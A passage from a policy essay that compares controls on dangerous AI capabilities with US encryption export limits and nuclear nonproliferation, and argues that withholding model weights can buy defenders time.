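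Those costs fell on ordinary users and American companies. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days with borrowed computers, and in 1997 a student at Berkeley broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Anyone banking or shopping with an export browser relied on encryption that a student could break. American companies had to maintain two versions of their products and lost customers to foreign rivals that had no such limit.

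The government relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1996, it allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. By then the software industry was lobbying hard, online commerce needed better security, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court as a restriction on free speech. Few people outside the security agencies still defended a limit that the government kept having to raise and that foreign competitors could ignore.

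In 2015, fifteen years after the government had lifted most of its limits on encryption exports, researchers discovered that many websites still supported export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The weakened software was still making people less safe, including Americans, whom the rules had never been meant to affect.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

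Toner rejects the nuclear model because the computing needed for a fixed AI capability keeps falling, while the fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon does not. Kemp's history complicates this contrast a little, since enrichment became far cheaper between the 1940s and the 1960s, and more countries have acquired the engineering skill for it since. But those changes took decades, while the figures from Pilz and colleagues imply that the cost of a fixed AI capability halves about every six and a half months.

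If a control doubles the cost of enriching uranium, a poor government may give up for good, because the price will be much the same in five years. The cost of an AI capability keeps falling, so an outsider who faces the same doubling only has to wait for the cost to halve again.

Centrifuges and reactors are physical objects, so Iran had to manufacture a replacement for each centrifuge that Stuxnet destroyed, and Syria had no way to replace its reactor. Nobody can bomb or sabotage every copy of an open-weight model. Encryption software is more like AI in this respect, since one copy of PGP abroad was enough to supply everyone. But a skilled programmer could write an encryption program alone from published mathematics, while training a frontier model takes a large computing centre. Withholding a model's weights should therefore delay outsiders for longer than the encryption rules delayed people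 who wanted PGP.

Nuclear controls also deal with a small number of governments. Kemp thinks a centrifuge programme may still be beyond loosely organised terrorist groups. Governments have trade, alliances and reputations to lose, and most of those that learned to enrich uranium never built a bomb. Sanctions like those Miller studied might persuade a government to stop its companies from publishing dangerous models, but they wouldn't deter someone who had already downloaded one and wanted to cause an epidemic.

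Delaying access to dangerous AI capabilities has an advantage over delaying nuclear weapons, because defenders can use the time to build protections. No equipment reliably protects a city from a nuclear weapon, so delaying a nuclear programme helped only if it led a government to change its mind, and nobody could predict when that would happen. Software patches, DNA screening and protective equipment don't depend on persuading the attacker. Engineers and manufacturers can estimate how long each will take, and a government can compare that estimate with the delay it expects.
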